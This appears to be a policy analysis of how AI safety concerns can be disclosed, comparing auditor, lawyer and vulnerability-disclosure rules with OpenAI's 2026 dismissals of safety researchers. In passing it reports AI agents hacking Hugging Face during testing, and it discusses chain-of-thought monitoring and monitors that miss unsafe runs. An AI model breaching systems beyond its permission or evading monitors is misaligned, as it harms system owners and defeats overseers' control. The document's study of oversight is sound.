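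The last condition is that **reports go to someone other than the party that could punish the reporter**. Pilots feared the FAA, so sending their reports to NASA was enough. AI employees mainly fear their employers, so they need a recipient outside the company, and the NRC is a closer model than NASA. Regulators in California and Europe already meet this condition for some reports. Companies' internal channels mostly do not, since the officer who receives a complaint may also have approved the release. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could partly meet this need if their contracts let them take reports from staff and pass them on.

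Confidentiality would be harder to achieve than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but perhaps six people have seen Dana's result, so her managers could guess who had reported it even without her name. The NRC withholds allegation counts for small companies for a similar reason, because an employer could more easily work out who had complained. A shared system for AI could wait for similar reports from several developers before issuing a general alert, but that would be too slow for a launch two weeks away.

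## How auditors, lawyers and software suppliers air disputes with clients

A developer cannot dismiss Halden, the testing firm, but Halden's other clients can stop hiring it. A firm that sells a service learns its clients' secrets, and each client expects it to keep them. Suppose Halden has five clients of equal size and publishes one client's 40 missed runs. It will probably lose that client and a fifth of its income. If two others decide that Halden is indiscreet and leave too, it loses three-fifths of its income, although neither had a quarrel with it. The clients with the most to hide have the best reason to leave, but a client with nothing to hide may also leave if it cannot tell whether Halden spoke out of duty or carelessness.

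Some older professions have reduced this problem by taking part of the decision about whether to report away from the firm. If the law requires every auditor to report a certain kind of problem, a client cannot conclude that an auditor who reports one is indiscreet. The client also cannot escape the rule by hiring another auditor, though it may look for one who finds fewer problems.

### When an auditor leaves

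An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company chooses the auditor and pays its fees. In the United States, a listed company that changes its auditor must therefore tell the public. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains that the company has four business days to file a notice with the SEC, whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the notice must cover

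- who ended the relationship, and when,
- whether the board or its audit committee approved the decision,
- whether the auditor's reports in the past two years contained an adverse opinion or a reservation, and
- whether the two sides had a serious disagreement in that time.

The company must disclose a disagreement with its auditor if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the two not resolved it. This applies even if they eventually resolved it in the auditor's favor.

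The company must also show the notice to the former auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it and, if not, where it disagrees. The company files the letter publicly, normally within ten business days of the notice. Because the law requires the company to ask for the letter, the auditor can contradict a former client without breaching confidentiality.

Ernst & Young (EY) used this procedure when it resigned from Super Micro Computer, a server maker, on 24 October 2024. In July it had raised concerns about transparency and internal controls, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, and the board had ordered a review. EY wrote in its resignation letter, which Capital Brief quotes, that it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated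 with the financial statements prepared by management". Super Micro disclosed the resignation on 30 October, the last day the rule allowed, and its shares fell by a third.

Super Micro disagreed with EY's decision to resign. Gerut (2024) reported in *Super Micro just hired a new auditor that might save it from* that the company hired another auditor within three weeks. In December a special committee concluded that the facts it had found did not support EY's resignation, according to a company filing that Equibles (2024) reproduces. Investors had learned about the dispute and roughly what it concerned within days, but they still did not know which statements EY had stopped believing, so they could not easily judge who was right.

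Most notices are less informative. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, describes research by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens on about 1,400 dismissals. The disagreements that companies disclosed did not help predict restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, apparently because companies disclosed them so rarely and inconsistently. The date of the dismissal was a better predictor. Companies usually appoint an auditor early in the financial year, so a dismissal in the second half suggests a sudden change of mind. Restatements were roughly 40% more likely after these late dismissals, so a 10% chance would become 14%. Yet companies were no more likely to disclose a dispute when they dismissed an auditor late in the year.

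The auditor's letter should correct such omissions, but if an auditor contradicts a former client, future clients can see it. Burks suggests that the SEC ask companies directly why they dismissed their auditors. When the SEC asked Blue Wave Group in 2010, the company gave a long list of complaints, including that the auditor's main contact was still a student.

### Whether critical auditors lose clients

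The best evidence that a firm loses other clients when it criticises one comes from *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019). Since 2004, auditors of larger American companies have had to report material weaknesses in a client's internal controls, meaning flaws that could let a serious error into the accounts. Cowle and Rowe compared audit offices that reported many weaknesses with those that reported few, using 4,996 yearly office records from 2004 to 2016. They excluded clients that changed auditor after a bad report, to measure how the others reacted.

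For each additional client with a reported weakness, an audit office's client growth over the next year was 2.2 percentage points lower and its fee growth 6.1 points lower. The average office had 13 clients, so it lost about one client for every three or four with a reported weakness. The loss was greater when the criticised client was large, and it faded after two years. Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* gives figures of 2.8% for clients and 4.2% for fees for the version that Cowle and Rowe published in 2022, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the method.

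Offices that report more weaknesses may differ from others in ways Cowle and Rowe could not control for, since bad reports were not assigned at random. But other results fit their explanation. Clients that left a critical office even though it had given them a clean report tended to move to a more lenient one, and the clients that stayed were less likely to have errors in their accounts. The clients that most needed a critical auditor therefore seem to have been the most likely to avoid one. An office may not mind losing some of them, since risky clients can lead to lawsuits.

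Auditors must also warn investors, in a going-concern opinion, if they have substantial doubt that a client can stay in business. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) cites research showing that clients who receive such an opinion and survive are significantly more likely to change auditor. Their survival does not prove the auditor wrong, since about 70% of clients with a 30% chance of failure will survive, but they may feel unfairly treated. If a client fails without warning, its auditor may face lawsuits and lose its reputation.

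Some companies look for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. A study described by the American Accounting Association estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample did this. Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. The researchers had to infer which companies were shopping, because companies do not admit to it.

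About 11% of American listed companies change auditor each year, according to *Data Points* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, so a change is not in itself suspicious. The figure rises to 29% after a major restatement, but some of those companies may have had good reason to replace an auditor who missed the error. *Auditors' Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence* (2025) examines 5,843 changes between 1995 and 2022 in which the auditor had raised a significant issue or had a dispute with the client. Only 657 of them, or 11%, followed a confirmed dispute. The client dismissed the auditor in 476 of those cases, and the auditor resigned in the other 181.

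Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, found that audit committees shielded auditors from dismissal more effectively when their members were more independent of management, knew more about governance and owned less of the company's stock. An AI developer could similarly let independent directors, rather than the executive who sets launch dates, decide whether to rehire an evaluator.

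### What lawyers may reveal

Lawyers have a stricter duty of confidentiality than auditors because they work for the client, not for investors. People are more likely to tell a lawyer about a dangerous plan if she will keep it secret, and she may then talk them out of it. ANA's *Rule 1.6* (2024) reproduces the American Bar Association (ABA) model rule on confidentiality, which states adopt with changes. Under that rule, a lawyer may reveal what is reasonably necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if the client has not broken any law.

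The ABA's rule once also required the harm to be imminent. FindLaw gives the example of a client that spills plutonium and does nothing about it. The plutonium may take years to poison anyone through the groundwater, so under the old rule the lawyer had to keep quiet. The ABA later dropped the imminence requirement. Minnesota's official comment, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, now treats later harm as reasonably certain if there is a present and substantial threat of it.

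States differ on what a lawyer should do about such a threat. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires lawyers to reveal it, while the ABA's model only permits them to. In Washington, D.C., the exception covers only criminal acts, according to the D.C. Bar, so a lawyer there could not use it to reveal that a client's lawful product is certain to kill people.

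None of these rules would clearly help in a case like Dana's. A lawyer who learned from the developer about the 40 misses would have to argue that a 5% chance of disaster is a substantial threat, and could lose her licence if the disciplinary authorities disagreed.

### Noisy withdrawal

Disputes between lawyers and clients are more often about money than about danger to life. Suppose a lawyer writes a letter confirming that a company owns the equipment it is offering as security for a loan, then discovers that the equipment does not exist. She has to stop helping the company, but if she leaves without saying why, the bank may keep lending because it trusts her letter. In a similar case in 1980, the lawyers for OPM Leasing, a computer-leasing company, learned of its fraud and resigned without telling anyone why. New lawyers, who had not been warned, then helped OPM obtain more fraudulent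 loans.

In a noisy withdrawal, the lawyer tells the bank that she has stopped acting for the company and disowns the letter, without giving a reason. She might write:

> "We no longer represent Northfield Leasing. Please do not rely on our letter of 3 March."

The bank now knows that something is wrong and which document to distrust, so it can stop lending and ask questions. The ABA's ethics committee endorsed this practice in 1992, and comments in the model rules still allow it. The lawyer keeps the client's secret only formally, because the bank may guess the reason. An innocent client also cannot rebut an accusation that nobody has made. The ABA's current model rule reduces the need for such hints by letting lawyers reveal some serious financial frauds that clients used their services to commit.

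After the Enron scandal, the SEC proposed requiring lawyers for listed companies to resign in some cases and notify the SEC that they had done so for professional reasons. Lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them. The SEC then proposed that the company disclose the resignation instead, much as companies do when an auditor leaves, but adopted neither proposal.

Halden could use a noisy withdrawal if the developer had already advertised Halden's test report and the contract allowed Halden to disown it. This would warn customers not to rely on the report without showing attackers how to get past the monitor. If the developer had never mentioned Halden in public, Halden would have nothing to disown.

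### Bans on publishing benchmark results

In software the roles are often reversed, because the customer finds the fault and the supplier writes the contract. Some licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, or measurements of how well a product performs, without the supplier's consent. Programmers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who published tests in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Oracle then banned the publication of benchmarks in its licence, and other database companies did the same.

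As suppliers argue, an incompetent tester can make a good product look slow by setting it up badly, but a supplier with a veto over publication can also approve only the flattering results. If ten customers test a database and the supplier lets the best three publish, readers will overestimate its speed even though every published figure is accurate. They can't infer much from the missing seven because they don't know anybody ran those tests.

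Software suppliers can discourage bad tests without banning customers from publishing results. Amazon's cloud business has let customers publish benchmarks if they include enough information for others to repeat the test and let Amazon test the customers' own products in return. Courts have occasionally intervened against bans. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made antivirus software, from using a notice that banned customers from publishing reviews or test results without its approval. The court objected to the notice because its wording was deceptive, so the decision did not establish a general right to publish.

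### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have developed a procedure for flaws that are dangerous to describe. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the supplier and sets a date on which she will publish. The supplier gets time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it, and it cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring her. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90:

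| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The team sends the supplier the technical details. |
| About day 7 | The team names the supplier and the product publicly and gives the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. |
| By day 90, if the supplier has fixed the flaw | The team waits 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it, and then publishes the details. |
| Day 90, if there is no fix | The team publishes the details, or allows up to 14 more days if a fix is nearly ready. |

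If attackers are already using the flaw, the supplier gets seven days to fix it instead of 90. The early announcement, which began as a trial in July 2025, tells people who depend on the product that a fix should be coming, while giving attackers little information they can use.

This procedure works because the researcher will publish unless she changes her mind, whereas Halden needs the developer's consent. It also depends on the researcher not having promised to stay silent, which some companies require when they pay rewards for reports.

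The 90-day deadline does not suit every AI flaw. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code in days, but a developer may need to redesign a weak monitor or retrain a model. If that work is unfinished by day 90, publishing how to exploit the flaw could help attackers more than users. Ninety days is also much too long for Dana, whose company launches in two weeks, and a seven-day deadline would suit her case better.

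### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 bans gag clauses on customer reviews in standard contracts that customers cannot negotiate. A business may not use such a contract to forbid honest reviews, charge a penalty for them or claim the copyright in them so that it can have them removed. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can sue a business merely for offering a contract with such a clause. Before the Act, an online shop called KlearGear cited a clause in its terms of sale to demand $3,500 from a Utah couple who had posted a bad review, and reported them to credit agencies when they didn't pay. The couple sued, and in 2014 a court awarded them more than $300,000.

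The Act still allows businesses to sue for defamation over lies, and it leaves trade secrets and other confidential commercial information protected. It excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, so Dana cannot use it against her NDA. Halden cannot use it either, because the Act covers reviews by individuals, and Halden is a company that negotiated its contract.

The Act may weaken some bans on publishing benchmark results, because its definition of a review includes a "performance assessment". An individual who buys an AI subscription on standard terms and tests the model could argue that the supplier cannot forbid her to publish the scores, but a company that ran the same test could not make that argument.

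### What outsiders learn from each device

| Device | Do outsiders learn that there is a dispute or flaw? | Do they learn what it is about? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor-change disclosure | Often not, though they always learn of the departure | Usually only in outline |
| Lawyer's exception for death or serious injury | Yes, if the lawyer warns them | As much as they need to prevent the harm |
| Noisy withdrawal | Yes | No, only which document to distrust |
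| Benchmark-publication ban | No | No |
| Vulnerability disclosure, before the deadline | Usually not, but yes under Project Zero's trial | No |
| Vulnerability disclosure, after the deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer Review Fairness Act | Yes, if a customer writes a review | Yes |

Revealing only that a dispute exists protects secrets, but it helps outsiders only if someone can find out the details. The auditor rule partly provides for this by requiring the company to state, if the two sides disagreed, whether it has authorised the old auditor to answer the new one's questions about the disagreement. The public may learn little more than that the auditor has left, but a competent successor can find out why before deciding whether to take the job. A bank that receives notice of a lawyer's noisy withdrawal can refuse to lend until the borrower explains. Users of an AI model have less power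 to demand an explanation, so announcing only that an evaluator had left would help them mainly if a regulator or another evaluator could then see the test results.

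## AI employees dismissed after raising concerns

When an AI developer dismisses a safety researcher, it usually treats its reasons as a private employment matter, so outsiders have to work out what happened from social media posts, leaks and short official statements. No rule requires the developer to announce the dismissal or gives the researcher a formal way to contradict its account on the record, as there is when a listed company dismisses its auditor.

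### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three wanted developers to keep AI reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search those steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, along with senior figures from OpenAI and its main rivals.

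In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

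Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt because of an investigation by METR. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR carry out a limited investigation and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had also complained inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property.

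On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Security officers called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal chats with him. The officers found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

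Nobody outside OpenAI has seen a written reason for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that "nothing was put in writing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. The table gives what each dismissed employee remembers OpenAI saying. The company has not confirmed these accounts in detail.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
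|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and opened a sensitive email by mistake |

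Balesni and Korbak also say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. Wang says she reported her mistake within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch wrote this opinion piece with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and it takes the researchers' side.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside safety assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with outside researchers. Zvi quotes their further request for clear rules on working with external safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Balesni wrote separately that the dismissals were "pretextual", meaning the stated reason hid the real one.

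OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, though Zvi points out that OpenAI would probably have endorsed them in public whether or not it meant to follow them.

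### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an inquiry into sensitive information, that Korbak had used Signal, and that Wang still had access to the executive's inbox. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal but did not dismiss the three for that reason alone.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether any of them broke a rule and whether their advocacy influenced the decision to dismiss them. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired permanently, denies being The Information's source. OpenAI did not accuse any of the three of that leak in its public statement. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and it later referred to a "pattern of misconduct",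 according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The public does not know which information OpenAI believes they mishandled, who leaked the design of Astra, or what happened to the other people whom security officers questioned. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing the email account, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something she did afterwards, but it hasn't said what. If her account is complete, her dismissal is hard to reconcile with the company's promise in its statement to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

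The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and anyone handling the logs of a major hack has reason to be careful. But a person leaking secrets would use the same setting, and once the messages are gone, neither side can use them to prove whether he disclosed anything.

OpenAI may also have had a reason to object to the setting that was unrelated to leaks. In August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company about the Hugging Face incident. They demanded that it preserve all relevant communications, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Letting messages about the investigation delete themselves might have breached that demand, although OpenAI didn't mention this in its statement. In the same letter, the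 attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect its employees from retaliation.

Some facts favour OpenAI's account. Its competitors would value the design of a new model, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from the three for some time. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and was glad to be allowed to say so. But Balesni was asking the board and executives to accept limits on how the company designs its models, which is a bigger concession than tolerating an employee's posts.

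### Congress and the courts

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. As members of the minority party, they could not force OpenAI to answer, but Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and could then issue subpoenas.

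The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, the employees warned internally about the same weakness that later mattered, and their warning did not help.

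None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack and dozens of other incidents. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Any internal documents OpenAI has to hand over in that case may show how its managers treated warnings from staff.

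### Other dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes he was really dismissed for taking concerns about the company's security to its board. Zvi notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, which made the company look worse because outsiders could judge whether the offence deserved dismissal. That gives OpenAI a reason to say less about later dismissals, even if its case is stronger.

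Sayidali and colleagues recount that the executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. That accusation is more damaging than a vague one would be, but it is also easier to test. In court, OpenAI would need to show who complained, when, and what its investigators found. Retaliation would be less likely if the complaint came before her objections to the product. If it came afterwards, she could argue that managers had gone looking for a reason to dismiss her, though the complaint could still be true.

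Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, says the company fired her in 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Her manager had approved it before executives blocked its publication, according to AIWI. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted it for review only a day before their deadline. He wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that the company had accepted her resignation.

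The two accounts of Gebru's departure overlap more than they seem to, because an employer can truthfully say that it accepted an offer to resign and still have been pleased to lose a critic. Her co-authors published the disputed paper a few months later, so the public could judge whether it was poor research. Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar judgement about the information that Korbak, Balesni and Wang supposedly mishandled.

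A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026. A court complaint gives only the employee's side, but the employer has to answer it, and a judge can order the employer to produce messages and personnel records that it would be unlikely to publish voluntarily.

### Six named cases

AIWI has compared six people who spoke out under their own names: Kokotajlo and Gebru, along with

- Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from its products,
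- Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China,
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, and
- Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures.

AIWI found that in all six cases the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something as a result. Three of the six founded organisations that work on holding AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he is still unemployed.

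The comparison is more useful for its individual accounts than for estimating how often each outcome occurs. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases before choosing these six and another 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. It does not give the outcomes of the remaining cases, so readers can't tell how often a company changed nothing. Beri and Baker's larger sample suggests that the order of events in the six cases is less typical than it looks, since half of the whistleblowers in that sample first reported outside their organisation. Most of the six did not work at a frontier developer, and several were not dismissed.

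AIWI relied on public information. It asked the whistleblowers for comments but did not contact the companies, so Google, for example, had no chance to correct AIWI's account of Gebru's departure. AIWI also credits some of the six whistleblowers with large effects on legislation, though it admits that nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's case led to SB 53. Legislators were already working on several of these subjects and might have passed similar laws anyway.

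In one of the anonymous cases, which is relevant to the October dismissals, insiders revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, documents and email. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records, to find which employees had known the leaked facts. Any company may look for leakers, and a list of people who knew a secret does not prove that any of them told a journalist. But in a small safety team the list may be very short, and it will include people who knew the secret because they had objected to it internally.

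### Why one case rarely proves retaliation

Some employees who raise concerns would have been dismissed anyway. Suppose an AI company dismisses 5% of its employees each year for ordinary reasons. If 400 employees have raised a safety concern, about 20 of them will lose their jobs that year even if managers never retaliate. If the company actually dismisses 30 of them, retaliation probably explains ten of the dismissals, but these figures do not show which ten. Each of the 30 has a one-in-three chance of being a victim of retaliation, so a court that requires proof that retaliation was more likely than not would reject all 30 claims if it had only this evidence.

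Someone who could see all the company's personnel records would notice that it dismisses 7.5% of people who raise concerns and 5% of everyone else. This is one reason to give a regulator the power to look for such patterns, as the NRC did at Saint Lucie.

OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates on the same day, which is some evidence of retaliation, but much weaker evidence than three unrelated dismissals would be. All three decisions came out of a single inquiry into contact with an outside safety researcher. Most people who talk to safety researchers care about safety, so even honest investigators would have questioned many critics.

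A company can also dismiss someone both for a real violation and in retaliation. Suppose a researcher breaks a messaging-app rule that managers normally ignore, and her managers fire her for it because they are tired of her objections.

### What a court would weigh

American courts often use a three-step test for retaliation claims, from the 1973 Supreme Court case McDonnell Douglas v. Green. The employee must first show that she did something the law protects and that her employer then punished her in circumstances that suggest a connection. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the punishment. Finally, the employee must show that this reason is a pretext. Some whistleblower laws make retaliation easier to prove. SB 53, for example, shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley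 Act do not have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate.

Direct proof, such as a message from a manager saying that a critic has to go, is rare. Courts usually have to rely on indirect evidence instead, including

- how soon the punishment followed the report,
- whether the people who made the decision knew about the report,
- whether the company followed its usual procedure,
- whether its explanation stayed the same, and
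- how it treated other employees who had done the same thing but had not complained.

The timing of the January dismissal looks more suspicious than that of the October ones because it came within weeks of the executive's objections. The three researchers dismissed in October had been raising concerns for months, so a dismissal on almost any date would have come soon after one of those concerns. Their dismissals also came soon after a leak inquiry.

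OpenAI's explanations in October have referred to sensitive information from the start, but their details have been less consistent, particularly about Wang. A court would want to know whether OpenAI had a clear rule on contact with METR before it dismissed the man it had assigned to work with METR. The lack of a written reason would matter less, because employment is usually at will.

The best evidence of whether OpenAI's explanation for the dismissals is true would probably be how it treated other employees who did the same thing. If ten employees had used Signal to discuss work with outsiders and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who had criticised it, its explanation would be hard to believe. The explanation would be much more credible if the company had dismissed all ten, including several who had never complained. OpenAI could check this in its own files, starting with the other people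 questioned in the leak inquiry.

The researchers could also lose in court even if everything they say is true. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so if OpenAI dismissed Balesni for talking too much to safety organisations, it may have treated him unfairly without breaking that law. He would have a better claim if he could show the company objected to what he told the board member and the executive, because the law protects some internal reports of catastrophic risk. He would still have to show that a design with less readable reasoning posed a danger specific and serious enough for the law to apply.

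Many employment disputes settle before a judge rules on them. The employee may get money and the company may avoid disclosing its files, but colleagues and the public do not learn what happened.

### Why colleagues may fall silent either way

Reading about these dismissals can make an OpenAI employee more cautious even if she doesn't know which account is right. Suppose she has found a problem and used to think she had a 1% chance of losing her job for mentioning it to an outside evaluator. If OpenAI punished the three for their advocacy, she might now put the chance at 10%. If it dismissed them for unknowingly breaking a rule, she might put it at 6%, because she could make the same mistake. If losing her job would cost her $500,000, the expected cost of speaking would rise from $5,000 to $50,000 on the first account and $30,000 on the second.

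She would be reassured only if she learned that the three had done something she would never do by accident, such as giving a rival the design of a model. OpenAI may have evidence of that kind. As Zvi concedes, publishing it would be difficult for legal, ethical and practical reasons, and the details might themselves be trade secrets. But because OpenAI has stayed silent, a legitimate dismissal could discourage staff about as much as a retaliatory one.

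The evidence that OpenAI's staff have become afraid to speak up is thin. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute, and no independent survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. OpenAI says its researchers argue about safety every day, often very critically, and that many of them already work productively with outside organisations. Both accounts could be true if staff still argue freely with one another but have become nervous about talking to outsiders.

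OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the dismissals by giving staff the clear rules that the three asked for, and it has partly done so. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Under the terms for another, Apollo Research, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

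Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and let Apollo indicate that something is missing.

Employees on the list now have less reason to fear that talking to Apollo will break a rule. Employees who are not on it also know the rule, but it will not encourage them to speak. If Dana worked at OpenAI and were not on the list, she could not tell Apollo privately about the 40 missed runs, because OpenAI would learn of her approach before the assessors could discuss her results.

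## Public resignations and open letters by AI employees

OpenAI says it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang for mishandling sensitive information. Employees who want to go public can lower the risk of that accusation by revealing nothing secret. They commonly do this by resigning and saying what they think of the company, or by staying and signing a statement with many colleagues. An ordinary NDA does not forbid saying "I think we are moving too fast", because that reveals no test result, though a non-disparagement clause might. However, such statements give readers an opinion and very little they can check.

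### The four requests of *A Right to Warn*

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn* in June 2024, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI and so had the most to lose. Readers had to trust the organisers that these six existed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

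The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Largely met at OpenAI, which still uses some mutual non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic says it has no terms that could deter safety disclosures. |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Partly met. California requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but it need not lead to an independent organisation. |
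| A culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Disputed, especially since OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met at OpenAI, whose policy treats media leaks as misconduct. EU law protects some such disclosures. |

The signatories limited the fourth request by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment.

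The letter did not cause all of these changes. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in May, after Vox's reports and before the letter appeared. California's law came more than a year later and resembles the letter's second request, but its drafters had other models to draw on.

### *Pacing the Frontier* and safety in numbers

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, called on the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

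Because the petition addressed the government, signatories did not have to accuse their own managers of anything. Involving the government also made practical sense because AI companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to slow down, as Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (The New York Times).

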